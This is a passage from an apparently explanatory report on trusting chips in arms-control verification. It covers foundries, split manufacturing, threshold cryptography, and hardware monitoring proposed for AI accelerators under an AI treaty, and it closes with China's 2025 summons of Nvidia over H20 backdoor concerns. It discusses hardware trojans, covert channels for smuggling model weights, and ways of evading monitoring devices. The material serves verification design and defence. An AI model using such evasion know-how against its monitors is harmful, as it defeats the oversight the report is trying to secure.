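The department's alternative was to use commercial factories and collect evidence about the chips they made, an approach it called quantifiable assurance. The evidence could include test results, records of each manufacturing step and checks on purchased circuit blocks. Factory staff would not need security clearances.

Industry was wary. *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), from the defence industry association NDIA, called the related idea of trusting no component by default "an unproven concept" for hardware. GlobalFoundries employees helped write it, and their company had an interest in keeping the older model, but the objection was reasonable. The department itself had told its Inspector General that it could not plan a transition until the new method had proved at least as protective as the old one, according to the Department of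 the Air Force's *MQA Report*.

An independent panel of 27 experts reviewed the approach in 2023 and recommended using both methods. ExecutiveGov reported that the panel favoured trusted foundries for classified chips and quantifiable assurance for parts that needed strong protection against tampering. In a treaty, the first use roughly corresponds to the host's fear of leaks and the second to the monitor's fear of false readings, although each side has some reason to worry about both.

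The US Department of Defense still uses both supplier accreditation and "evidence-based assurance". *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics*, a department instruction that took effect in June 2025, directs military organisations to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. It also allows them to use evidence-based assurance or other approved methods of managing risk. The instruction lists the use of an accredited supplier as one kind of evidence, alongside test results and a chip's security features.

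In August 2026 the NSA published a catalogue of threats to custom chips and a guide to the first of three planned levels of assurance. Rambus, a chip technology company, explains that the guide starts from accredited suppliers and recommends extra checks on any work done outside them. The guide mainly covers packages that contain a single piece of silicon. The department has also kept looking for factories. *DMEA Issues Solicitation $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract* (Jamison, 2026) describes a plan to give it quicker access to several commercial foundries in the United States.

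### One side's trusted factory is the other's suspect

If the United States offered Russia a radiation detector with chips from an accredited American foundry, the accreditation would mean that the American government had vetted the staff, inspected the processes and controlled the route to the customer. An American general would have good reason to trust those chips. But Russia might reasonably prefer chips from an ordinary shop, because the same controls would give the American government the access it would need to plant a trojan.

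The programme also promises to protect chips from anyone trying to reverse-engineer them or find their weaknesses, but a treaty partner would need to do both before accepting the detector. Although the United States could waive that protection for a treaty chip, the chip would then need a separate arrangement from the one that made Americans trust the foundry.

In principle, measured evidence is more useful for treaty monitoring than security clearances are. Russia has no reason to trust an American clearance, but it could repeat a test or image a sample chip itself. Records made inside the factory are less useful, because anyone who altered the chip could have altered the records too.

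### A factory in a neutral country

With a neutral factory, neither party would control production, but either could still secretly corrupt it. Suppose each had a 10 percent chance of doing so, independently of the other. Each party would then face a 10 percent risk from the other, much lower than if it used the other's own factory. But the chance that at least one had corrupted the factory would be 19 percent (1 − 0.9²).

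The real risk could be much higher, because once both governments knew where the treaty chips came from, each would have a reason to recruit an employee there. The neutral government might also favour one side or come under pressure from it. That government would need something like the American programme to vet the staff, and both parties would have to trust the people who ran it. A factory whose staff did not know they were making treaty chips would be safer, but using one amounts to a blind buy.

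Neutrality also has to last, because arms control treaties can run for decades. The IBM factories went from trusted to uncertain because their owner decided to sell them. Buying all the chips at the start, as Tolk advised, would reduce that risk.

### Watching a production run together

Inspectors from both sides could instead supervise the manufacture. Checking the masks would be much more useful than watching the machines, because silicon wafers spend weeks going through hundreds of steps, mostly inside closed equipment. A foundry normally needs an altered mask to add a gate, replace a cell, reroute a wire or change the pattern of doping. If both parties compared every mask with the agreed layout and then guarded the masks together, they would block most of the changes that are hard to find in a finished chip.

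A cheat could still swap a mask during the run, alter a machine's settings or substitute different chips afterwards. The comparison is also harder for advanced chips. Their masks are distorted to compensate for the way light blurs fine patterns, so inspectors need software to predict what each mask will print. Joint supervision also does not protect against a trojan already in the agreed layout.

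A commercial foundry might refuse to let foreign inspectors near its other customers' work. Two governments could conceivably avoid this problem by buying a factory together and using it only for treaty chips. The factory could be an old one, since treaty instruments can use old technology, as the information barrier built around a 1970s processor shows. A participant in the National Academies workshop noted that a factory three or four generations behind the leading edge would cost a small fraction of its original price. This would weaken the Defense Science Board's objection to the cost of a government foundry, though the governments would still have to pay for a factory that stood idle most of the year.

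### Splitting a chip between two factories

In split manufacturing, as NDIA describes it, an untrusted factory usually makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted factory adds the upper layers. Employees at the first factory can see the gates but not all the connections between them, so a dishonest employee has trouble working out which gate to attack. Splitting the work at a lower layer hides more of the circuit. NDIA adds that researchers have published several attacks that undermine this protection.

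The method suits a company that wants to hide its design from a supplier. In a treaty, the host and the monitor would normally design the chip together, so if the host's factory made the transistors, the host would already know which ones would control the green light. The monitor could restore some uncertainty by choosing among several approved wiring plans after the host's factory had finished, provided the transistors suited all of them. As with a rearranged FPGA circuit, that would not stop a trojan that worked with any wiring.

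The second factory can also tamper with the chip, because it can reroute the upper wires. If it belonged to the monitor, the host would have to check those layers for information leaks. Splitting a chip's manufacture between the two parties therefore gives both a chance to tamper, and neither gets a chip it can fully trust.

### Two chips that check each other

Each party could instead make a complete chip in its own trusted factory, and the instrument could use both. The Defense Science Board describes a general version of this, in which several independent copies receive the same input and the system uses the majority answer. Three copies can tolerate one bad chip, and five can tolerate two. This works only if the same attack does not affect several copies, and it costs more than three times as much as a single chip.

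Two distrustful governments would have trouble agreeing on who should make the third copy, because its maker would decide every disagreement between the other two. They could instead use two chips, one from each side, and have the instrument show green only if both chips do. The host could not fake a green light with its own chip. The monitor could force a red one, but both sides would see that the chips disagreed and know that something was wrong.

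However, copying the calculation does not protect secrets. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) notes this weakness in earlier designs. Each copy needs the full radiation spectrum, so the monitor's chip would hold exactly what the host wants to hide. Adding chips from more suppliers would add more places from which the spectrum could leak.

### A key that no single chip holds

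Mavroudis and colleagues designed a device called Myst that divides a secret among chips instead of copying it. The device stores cryptographic keys, generates random numbers, decrypts messages and signs them. Its designers assume that some of the chips may contain trojans, that nobody can tell which, that the bad chips may work together, and that the attacker controls the wiring between the chips. The key stays secret as long as at least one chip has no trojan. It stays secret even if every chip has one, provided the trojans belong to rivals who do not cooperate.

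The arithmetic resembles the ElGamal example from the silo sensor. Myst uses elliptic curves, but the same steps work with the earlier prime of 23 and base of 5. Three chips from different makers create a key as follows:

1. Each chip picks a secret number at random. Suppose they pick 3, 10 and 15.
2. Each chip calculates 5 to the power of its secret number, mod 23. This gives 10, 9 and 19, the chips' public shares.
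3. Each chip sends the others a hash of its public share.
4. When every chip has received all the hashes, the chips reveal their public shares and check them against the hashes.
5. They multiply the public shares. The product, 10 × 9 × 19 mod 23 = 8, is the group's public key.

The matching secret key is the sum of the three secret numbers, 28, or 6 mod 22. No chip ever calculates it. If the makers of the first two chips pool their secret numbers, they have 3 and 10 but still need the 15. They can see the third chip's public share, 19, but with realistic numbers they could not calculate the secret number from it.

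Each chip must send a hash before it sees the other shares, so a cheating chip can't adjust its own share to suit them. Without the hashes, the third chip could wait until it had seen 10 and 9, then announce a public share of 3. The group's public key would become 10 × 9 × 3 mod 23 = 17, which is 5^7 mod 23. The chip would have chosen 3 to get that result, so it would know that the whole secret key was 7.

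### Signing and decrypting with shares

To sign a message, each chip also needs a fresh secret number that it uses only once. The chip sends out the public value of that number, calculated in the same way as a public share. The computer that requested the signature multiplies these public values together and sends the product to the chips with a hash of the message. The chips use the product and the hash to calculate a challenge number, which is 2 in this example. Each chip then multiplies its share of the key by 2 and subtracts the result from its one-time number, mod 22.

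| | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret share of the key | 3 | 10 | 15 | 6, never calculated |
| Public share | 10 | 9 | 19 | 8 |
| One-time secret number | 7 | 6 | 12 | 3, never calculated |
| Public value of that number | 17 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Share of the signature | 1 | 8 | 4 | 13 |

The signature consists of 13 and the challenge number, 2. Anyone can check it by calculating 5^13 × 8^2 mod 23, which is 10, and confirming that 10 and the message produce the challenge number 2. Each chip blocks reuse of a one-time number, since two signatures made with the same one could reveal the chip's share of the key.

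Decryption works similarly. Each chip uses its share of the key to calculate a partial result, and the user's computer combines these results to recover the message. No chip ever holds the message or the whole key.

To produce a random number, each chip generates its own number and sends it encrypted to the user's computer, which combines the numbers and hashes the result. One untampered chip is enough to make the result unpredictable. If two rigged chips always contribute zeros and an untampered one contributes a fair coin toss, the combined toss is still fair. This would have helped with the seismic stations, whose builder could have rigged the key generator.

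The signing procedure appears to allow a subliminal channel, because the chips do not exchange hashes before revealing the public values of their one-time numbers. A rigged chip that received the others' values first could hide bits in the combined value, as in the Cuckoo's Channel. Adding the same exchange of hashes used for key generation would prevent this but make signing slower.

The security proof for the signatures also covers only a fixed number of signing requests, and its guarantee weakens steeply as that number grows. A treaty sensor that signed a reading every minute for years would need a scheme with a stronger proof.

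### A board with 120 smart-card chips

Mavroudis and colleagues built Myst from 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three. Each group combined chips from different manufacturers. A programmable chip passed messages between them, but nobody had to trust it, because the smart-card chips signed what they sent and encrypted anything secret.

Decrypting a message took about 119 milliseconds and signing one took about 517. These times hardly changed as the group grew from one chip to ten, because the chips worked in parallel. Creating a key required the chips to communicate, and a group of three took about 303 milliseconds longer than a single chip. With all 40 groups running, the board could decrypt 315 messages or sign 77 per second, far more than a seismic station or an electronic seal would need.

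The board shows that the method is practical with chips anyone can buy. The researchers did not plant hardware trojans in the chips, so the evidence for secrecy comes mainly from the mathematics.

That evidence also depends on how independent the chips are. If each has a 10 percent chance of containing a trojan, independently of the others, all three will have one 0.1 percent of the time (0.1³). If there is also a 1 percent chance that all three makers bought the same rigged circuit block, the risk rises to about 1.1 percent, and adding a fourth chip with the same block would barely reduce it.

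### Rival suppliers in a treaty device

A treaty can provide two independent chip makers, which a commercial buyer would struggle to find. If the host supplies one chip and the monitor the other, the two makers are very unlikely to share their secrets. Two chips are then enough, and each government can use the factory it trusts most. This makes the American trusted foundry programme useful in a treaty, because Russia would not have to trust its chips.

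In the 1978 silo unit, an American chip and a Soviet chip could each have held half the signing key. Neither country could then have forged a "missile" or "no missile" message without the other's chip, so Moscow could not have invented evidence of cheating. Simmons had the same aim when he proposed linking authentication systems supplied by different parties. Myst goes further by producing a single ordinary-looking signature with a key that nobody has ever held.

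Either party could still disable the device by making its own chip stop working, though for most treaty equipment a visible breakdown is probably less dangerous than an undetected leak. Some versions of the method need only two of three chips, so the device keeps working if one fails or is disabled. But any two chips could then reveal the key, so a treaty would need a third supplier that would not side with either party.

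Mavroudis and colleagues also rely on a trusted operator who picks the chips, checks the software and loads it. Two governments would not agree on such a person, but each could prepare its own chip, since the key stays secret if at least one chip and its software are uncompromised. The monitor's chip would then have to withstand physical attack for years in the host's territory. The prototype's chips met a high commercial standard for this, which may not be enough to stop a state with its own laboratory.

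A signed statement can be false even if the key is perfectly protected. Myst's chips check that a request comes from an authorised computer, but they cannot check whether its contents are correct. If the Americans had controlled the link between the missile sensor and the two chips, they could have sent both chips a "no missile" statement to sign for a full silo, and the Soviet chip would have produced a valid signature.

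Splitting a detector's measurement among chips in the same way is much harder than splitting a key. In principle, each chip could hold a share of the radiation spectrum that looked random by itself, and the chips could jointly compute whether to show a green or red light. The Defense Science Board said in 2017 that such calculations, known as multi-party computation, needed more research before they would be practical.

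Faster methods would still leave a problem at the detector. The chips in Myst create their shares of the key separately, so the whole key never exists in one place. A radiation measurement, however, starts as a single series of pulses from one instrument, and some circuit has to read those pulses before dividing them into shares. If the host built that circuit, the host could change the counts before they were divided, and if the monitor built it, the entire spectrum would pass through the monitor's hardware.

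## Monitoring features proposed for AI accelerators

Equipment for monitoring an AI treaty would have the same problem as a plutonium detector, because the circuits that gather the evidence would also handle the host's secrets, in this case AI models and the data that companies and governments use with them. Two long studies examine how rival states might verify such a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a monitor could check compliance with each of a few possible treaty rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking, three that use technology and three that rely on people, such as whistleblowers. This literature often calls the host the "prover" and the monitor the "verifier".

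### What a treaty might ask the chips to report

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights through a huge number of calculations, usually on thousands of accelerators at once. A treaty could limit those calculations, require safety tests before a state deploys a model widely, or ban certain uses. Scher and Thiergart examine three monitoring tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not part of a large training run, and confirming that a model submitted for testing is the real one.

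A chip could report its location by exchanging messages with servers in known places. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 500 kilometres from the server. A host can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Here the monitor wants to know the location, whereas in 1978 the danger was that a device would reveal which silo it was in. The host may accept the method because it gives only a rough position.

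The chip must also prove its identity by signing its replies with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem. If the host extracted the key, another device near the servers could answer while the chip worked elsewhere. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests the same kind of report for export controls, so that owners could show they had not passed chips to banned buyers.

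Reports about a chip's workload are harder to design. A host might want to prove that it trained a model with fewer calculations than the treaty allows, but without giving the exact number or revealing the method. The report would show only a yes or no, like the light on an information barrier.

Inspectors could do some of this monitoring without special chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a short version of Scher and Thiergart's study, notes that they could almost immediately visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. But counting chips does not show what they are computing.

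### Functions inside the accelerator

The most direct design uses security features in the accelerator itself. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, carries an approved signature. Baker and colleagues outline how such firmware could produce certificates of what the chip did. The host declares which code, model and data it is using, the firmware compares the declaration with what is running, and the chip signs the result. The chip also counts its certificates, so the host cannot discard an unfavorable one without detection.

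The accelerator's designers and the factory that makes it are best placed to hide a trojan in this system. They could help the host by making the chip certify a permitted workload while running a forbidden one, or help the monitor by making the chip leak the model's weights, which it needs to run the model.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) presents a design that would also enforce rules. Small security blocks, repeated many times across the accelerator to make the switch hard to remove, check whether the user has a valid licence. Anyone who corrupted the licensing system could therefore shut down the host's computers. A rigged plutonium detector could leak a secret or falsely indicate a violation, but it could not disable the host's missiles. China has raised a similar fear about Nvidia's chips.

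Baker and colleagues write that on-chip monitoring faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" and that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. In 2020 researchers broke a certified security module from Intel, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. These flaws were presumably accidental, but a deliberate flaw could look just like an accidental one, so a monitoring party that found one could not easily prove bad faith.

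Makers also have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security, and they usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. In an example from Baker and colleagues, replacing four million accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The proposed remedy is to disclose the design and examine a random sample of chips layer by layer. To save time, a laboratory could strip many copies at once, each to a different layer. If the monitor also distrusts the designer, it must verify both that the chip matches the design and that the design contains no trojan. Re-running the design software would help with the first task, but doing so for a modern chip can require 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

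### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, called a flexHEG, which puts the monitoring functions in a separate "guarantee processor" between the accelerator and the outside world. This processor checks whether the data and instructions passing in and out follow the agreed rules, and signs a statement of the result. It can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it. Breaking into the sealed enclosure around both chips wipes the secret keys and, in some versions, destroys the accelerator.

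The accelerator's maker could build the guarantee processor into the chip, or someone else could add it later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that accelerators with the built-in version would displace ordinary ones in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the maker starts work. It describes the network card, which connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre, as a promising place for a version that could be deployed sooner. Data passing between accelerators in different servers has to go through the network card, and some companies already make their own cards.

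A dedicated processor is easier to examine than an accelerator because it can be smaller and simpler, and its designers can publish everything without revealing the accelerator maker's trade secrets. But it would still be complex by the standards of arms control. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to double-check one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. If transistor count rose in proportion to computing power, a processor with 1/192 of the power of an 80-billion-transistor accelerator would have about 400 million transistors, roughly 100,000 times as many as the 6502 processor that Kütt and Glaser chose for their warhead detector.

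The guarantee processor is also an attractive target for a trojan, which could leak weights, sign false statements or block the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips, using FPGAs, or installing three processors from different makers and following the majority. They concede that adding processors may make it easier for a single corrupted one to sabotage the accelerator.

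*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adapts this to two rival blocs. Each bloc designs and makes one guarantee processor, all data passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. As with paired chips in a plutonium detector, the monitor's processor would receive the host's secrets but could not add anything to the output without causing a mismatch. The two processors would have to generate any random numbers jointly, as in the silo example.

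The circuit that compares the outputs then becomes the weak point. Aarne and Petrie say both blocs would have to trust the enclosure around it. They suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's but leave the technical details for later.

Aarne and Petrie propose protecting manufacture by locking the factory's machines to the approved design, posting staff from each bloc, and sending finished chips to randomly chosen test centres. Inspectors would then thoroughly test about one finished device in 1,000 and image at least some of those. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even an imperfect version of these measures would probably make production too hard to attack to be the preferred target. This is plausible for a saboteur who alters one batch, but less so for a trojan already in the approved design.

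### Devices on the network cables

The third design monitors the cables and leaves the accelerators unmodified. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, and the monitor later checks whether the data fits the host's account of its work. According to Baker and colleagues, taps close to the chips would capture the most information, but they would have to handle terabytes per second on connections whose designs are often proprietary. Taps between servers would have to handle about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so they would probably record only random samples.

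Baker and colleagues warn that someone could build a tap for spying or sabotage. They recommend one simple, public design for everyone, with the host scanning the devices and limiting how much they can transmit. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to make the search for trojans largely unnecessary. They build on earlier proposals, including the "digital perimeters" of Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Their gateway would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and handle outgoing data as follows:

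1. The host and the monitor each supply random numbers. Each commits to its numbers before seeing the other's, and the device combines them.
2. A circuit called an active warden overwrites the spare fields in each packet of data, using the combined numbers where the fields have to be random. The host therefore cannot hide a message there.
3. The warden sends the packets out on a fixed schedule, to remove signals hidden in their timing.
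4. A processor that the monitor trusts computes a hash of the packets' contents and sends only the hash to the monitor.
5. A glass splitter in the fibre gives the host a copy of the hash, which the host checks against its own calculation.
6. A circuit that the host trusts re-sends the hash at controlled times, and the monitor's processor checks that it has not changed.

The monitor can later ask for the data behind any hash. The host must produce data that matches the hash, and a secure facility then re-runs the computation and reports only whether the host's account was true. If the host misreported one record in 1,000, a random sample of 3,200 records would have a 96 percent chance of including a false one.

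The idea of an active warden comes from Simmons, who described it in the 1980s. The gateway avoids the flaw he found in the silo unit because a set of data has only one correct hash. Even if the monitor's processor contains a trojan, it cannot put extra information in the hash without the host noticing, so the host does not have to prove that the processor is clean.

The host could still smuggle out the results of forbidden work. Cankaya and colleagues give worst-case estimates for a data centre with 200,000 accelerators:

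| Hidden channel | Possible leak | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small variations in the AI's answers | About 40 million bits a second | Make the answers exactly reproducible |
| Number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond window | About 1,900 bits a second per 100-gigabit link | Fix the number for each connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Set a standard order |
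| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Look for unusual failure rates |

At 40 million bits a second, the host could extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This channel exists because two runs of the same model can differ slightly even when the host is not cheating, so a checker has to tolerate some variation. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent software that removes this variation. If it works at scale, it would nearly eliminate the largest leak in the table.

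The gateway also has a narrower purpose than the other designs. It blocks the removal of large results, but does not stop a forbidden computation or limit hidden messages coming in. A host that needed only a short answer could still get it out. The researchers have tested the idea only in a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second, about 2,600 times slower than one 100-gigabit link. They expect a hardware demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

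The other designs are also at an early stage of development. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to publish its first design profile in late 2026, with working demonstrations to follow.

### An argument against shared trusted chips

Naci Cankaya, who led the gateway study, thinks the field should largely give up on chips that two rival states can both trust. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, Cankaya cites the history of nuclear warhead inspections. Researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for these inspections, and in Cankaya's view they failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

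That is a fair reading of the cases so far, in which the most convincing designs used a 1970s processor or separate transistors. But Cankaya overstates the difficulty of detecting trojans made by altered doping, calling it nearly impossible even with an electron microscope. The method that Sugawara and colleagues used can reveal them.

Cankaya proposes that each side bring its own computer to an isolated room in the host's data centre. Both computers receive the same sample of evidence, re-run the work and check whether it was allowed. The verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree. The only parts both sides need to inspect are simple optical ones, such as splitters made by fusing two glass fibres. If examining a part under a microscope is not enough, the inspectors can replace it and take the old one to a laboratory.

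The monitor's computer sees the host's data in this arrangement, so it must never leave with that data in its memory, and the host has to control every outgoing cable and every person who leaves. The monitor's computer could also leak data one bit at a time by deliberately disagreeing, a method Desmedt described in 1988. Cankaya proposes setting a limit on such faults and investigating if they exceed it.

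Cankaya's plan has an advantage over warhead inspections because it preserves the evidence, whereas the AVNG erased its measurements. The host stores the data, the monitor stores the hashes, and both can re-examine old work with new software, so a cheat would also have to evade methods developed later.

### Millions of chips instead of one detector

Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 accelerators in 2024, up from half a million in 2023. A precise system might need a monitoring device for every accelerator, and therefore millions of devices, whereas the AVNG was a single instrument.

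Random sampling is much more effective against rigged chips than against a single rigged detector, because a host needs thousands of rigged chips to train a large model in secret. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspectors who test one device in 1,000 have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 rigged devices. (Their footnote gives the formula the wrong way round, but the figure is right.) With 10,000 rigged devices, the chance is above 99.99 percent.

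Sampling does little to prevent model theft. Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model might require only one compromised device, and the same sample would have a 0.1 percent chance of including it. Sampling from large lots therefore protects a monitor worried about secret training much better than a host worried about losing its weights.

These figures assume that the inspectors can recognise a rigged device. At the rate estimated earlier, one microscope would need about 14 years to image a large accelerator, so a sample of 2,000 would take 28,000 microscope-years. A guarantee processor 1/192 of the size would take about 27 days, and 2,000 of them would take roughly 150 microscope-years. That would be expensive but conceivable for two large governments. They could also image only part of the sample.

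Inspecting only the small guarantee processor is not enough if it relies on the accelerator for information, because an altered accelerator could send false data about its work even to a processor that has not been tampered with. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer to place the processor on the main data path, where it can observe the traffic without relying on the accelerator's reports.

### Few factories and private designs

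Treaty parties could commission a simple detector chip from many factories, or each use their own. They would have much less choice for advanced accelerators. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) notes that most chip designers depend on offshore foundries, especially for the most advanced chips. A new factory costs about $20 billion, according to the UK's Council for Science and Technology. If one party has influence over the factory, the other may have no other manufacturer to use.

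The same concentration makes the industry easier to watch. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies can make the chips. An expert told Baker and colleagues that many people in a manufacturing company would normally know about a change to a chip's masks. This would deter a lone saboteur more than a government that could order the staff to keep quiet.

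*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews the available defences and finds none sufficient by itself. It recommends the strictest checks for the most critical chips and proposes neutral authorities to carry them out. Such authorities would be as tempting a target for infiltration as a neutral factory.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle with AI chips than with warheads. A new accelerator contains no model and no nuclear secret, so a monitor can buy one and cut it open. The host would want to be sure that a used chip held no trace of its model's weights, but a model probably loses value as newer ones appear, while a warhead design can stay secret for decades.

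The design belongs to a company, which may refuse to publish it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company might lose less by publishing than it seems, because much of the leading chip designers' intellectual property has reportedly already been stolen. That argument is unlikely to persuade a company to disclose the rest, so a treaty would probably have to require disclosure or provide compensation for it.

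### Updates and years in the host's hands

Kouzes and colleagues wanted inspectors to re-authenticate a warhead instrument after every upgrade. Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors stop the accelerator from working unless they regularly install new firmware, for example every three months. At that rate, a device that had already passed inspection would receive 20 updates over five years, and each could introduce a hidden function.

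An open design makes this manageable because both sides can read the new code, sign it and use a hash to confirm that every device received the same file. The updates also let the parties fix firmware flaws that would otherwise remain for the life of the chip. But if both sides must approve each update, either could stop the other's accelerators within three months by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider extending the life of old firmware when the parties disagree, but this would leave known flaws unfixed for longer.

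The host's long possession of the chips is a harder problem. Inspectors under New START kept their detector in sight while they used it. Accelerators would be more like the 1978 silo units, because they would run in the host's buildings for years. Petrie and Aarne know of only four commercial devices with the highest American rating for protecting cryptographic equipment. Nobody has publicly broken them, but they think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. An accelerator's enclosure would also have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so it would need openings for air or coolant, or a layer thin enough to conduct the heat.

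Breakdowns would give the host regular excuses to remove equipment. Meta's experience of training a model on 16,384 accelerators suggests about one unexpected failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours, or 96 a day in a data centre with 200,000 accelerators. Not every failure means replacing a chip, but inspectors would have to track any chips that left the data centre. Aarne and Petrie want failed devices to go to a trusted facility for destruction, and they suggest that every device log when it was switched off, so that the host has to explain any gaps. Fixed cameras, which data centres already use for ordinary security, could monitor the racks between inspections.

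### Built in or kept separate

The argument for building monitoring into the accelerator is that only the accelerator has direct access to everything it does. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip methods to eventually have the smallest margin of error, because outside devices have to infer the work from traffic, heat or power use. A monitoring circuit on the same piece of silicon is also harder to disconnect than a separate device. A factory that prints this circuit with the same masks as the rest of the accelerator cannot easily make a secret batch without the circuit.

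Separate devices are attractive because the parties can choose who makes them, and each government can use its own trusted foundry. The parties can also add the devices to existing accelerators, keep the design simple and replace it if someone finds a flaw, without asking a chip company to sacrifice speed.

Some of these devices could use old manufacturing processes, whose features are much easier to inspect. A power meter or a circuit that compares two short hashes does not need a modern chip, but a tap on a fast fibre does. The 6502 runs at about one million cycles a second and handles eight bits at a time, so even at one byte per cycle it would be 12,500 times too slow for a 100-gigabit link. Cankaya also points out that the part that turns light into bits contains its own sophisticated signal processor. The electronics behind the glass splitter are therefore hard to inspect, even though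 the splitter itself is simple to check.

For an agreement in the next few years, the separate devices look like the better choice, because the parties could install them on existing chips without first settling whether the accelerator can be trusted. The parties would have to accept that some computing might go unseen. Baker and colleagues think outside monitoring suits a treaty that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. The same share is likely to matter more each year, because data centres are growing and developers need less computing to reach the same level of AI ability.

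## China's suspicion of hidden functions in Nvidia chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether someone abroad could track its H20 accelerator or switch it off. The regulator cited American lawmakers' proposal for location checks on exported AI chips as a reason for concern. No treaty covered the chip, and China had not agreed to any monitoring.

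### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market within American export rules, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reported that the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip about two weeks before the summons.

In May, American lawmakers proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to verify where advanced AI chips are, in order to stop smuggling to China. Vietnam Star names Senator Tom Cotton as a sponsor. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) connects the summons with a bill from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, and with the AI Action Plan that President Trump had released the week before.

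The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

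In treaty terms, the Chinese data centres resembled the host and the United States resembled the monitor. Brotz's rule is that the last party to have sole control of a device is the first suspect, so a newly delivered H20 was monitor-provided equipment. The regulator was asking for the evidence a host needs to certify such equipment. Once the chip had spent a few months in a Chinese data centre, China would become the first suspect, and the United States would have little reason to believe the chip's location reports.

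### The allegation and the evidence

The regulator said it was concerned because American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips and because American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have mature tracking and location, and remote shutdown technologies", in the wording quoted by TRT World.

The first is a fact about a bill that had not passed, and the second reports what other people had said, so neither is a measurement of an H20. Direct evidence might have been a recording of an unexplained message leaving an H20 server, a firmware routine that accepted a shutdown command, or a photograph of a circuit with no declared purpose.

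The word "mature" is also ambiguous, because a company can know how to locate its chips without having built a tracker into any of them. Caixin took the statement to mean that the technologies were already in the H20.

Nvidia can vouch for what it designed, but its denial could not rule out a function added without its knowledge at a foundry or packaging plant. The denial also concerned backdoors, while the regulator had asked about vulnerabilities as well. An accidental flaw can give an attacker the same control as a deliberate one, and no manufacturer can promise that a complex chip is free of accidental flaws.

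### What each side could have checked

Chinese laboratories could buy an H20 and examine it without Nvidia's permission. How much they could learn depended on the function they were looking for.

| Suspected function | What it needs | A test on purchased chips | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | A message going out | Record everything the server sends | Data hidden in permitted messages |
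| Shutdown on command | A message coming in | Study the firmware and try suspicious commands | A long secret code |
| Shutdown after a set time | A clock or counter | Run the chip with its clock set forward | A counter that the tester cannot reach |
| Accidental flaw | An attacker who finds it | Attack the chip in the laboratory | Flaws that nobody has found yet |

Tracking is the easiest of these to test for. If a chip secretly reported its position once every 30 days, a laboratory that recorded one server's traffic for a week would have a 23 percent chance of capturing the report. With 20 servers reporting on unrelated days, the chance of capturing at least one report would be over 99 percent (1 − (23/30)^20). But a careful designer would hide the report in a message the owner expected, such as a digital signature, as the Soviets could have done with the silo units.

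A shutdown trigger is much harder to find by testing, but even without finding it, the owner can reduce the danger by keeping the chip off the internet and filtering its inputs. This is feasible for a company training its own model in a closed data centre, but less so for a cloud provider whose chips handle requests from thousands of strangers.

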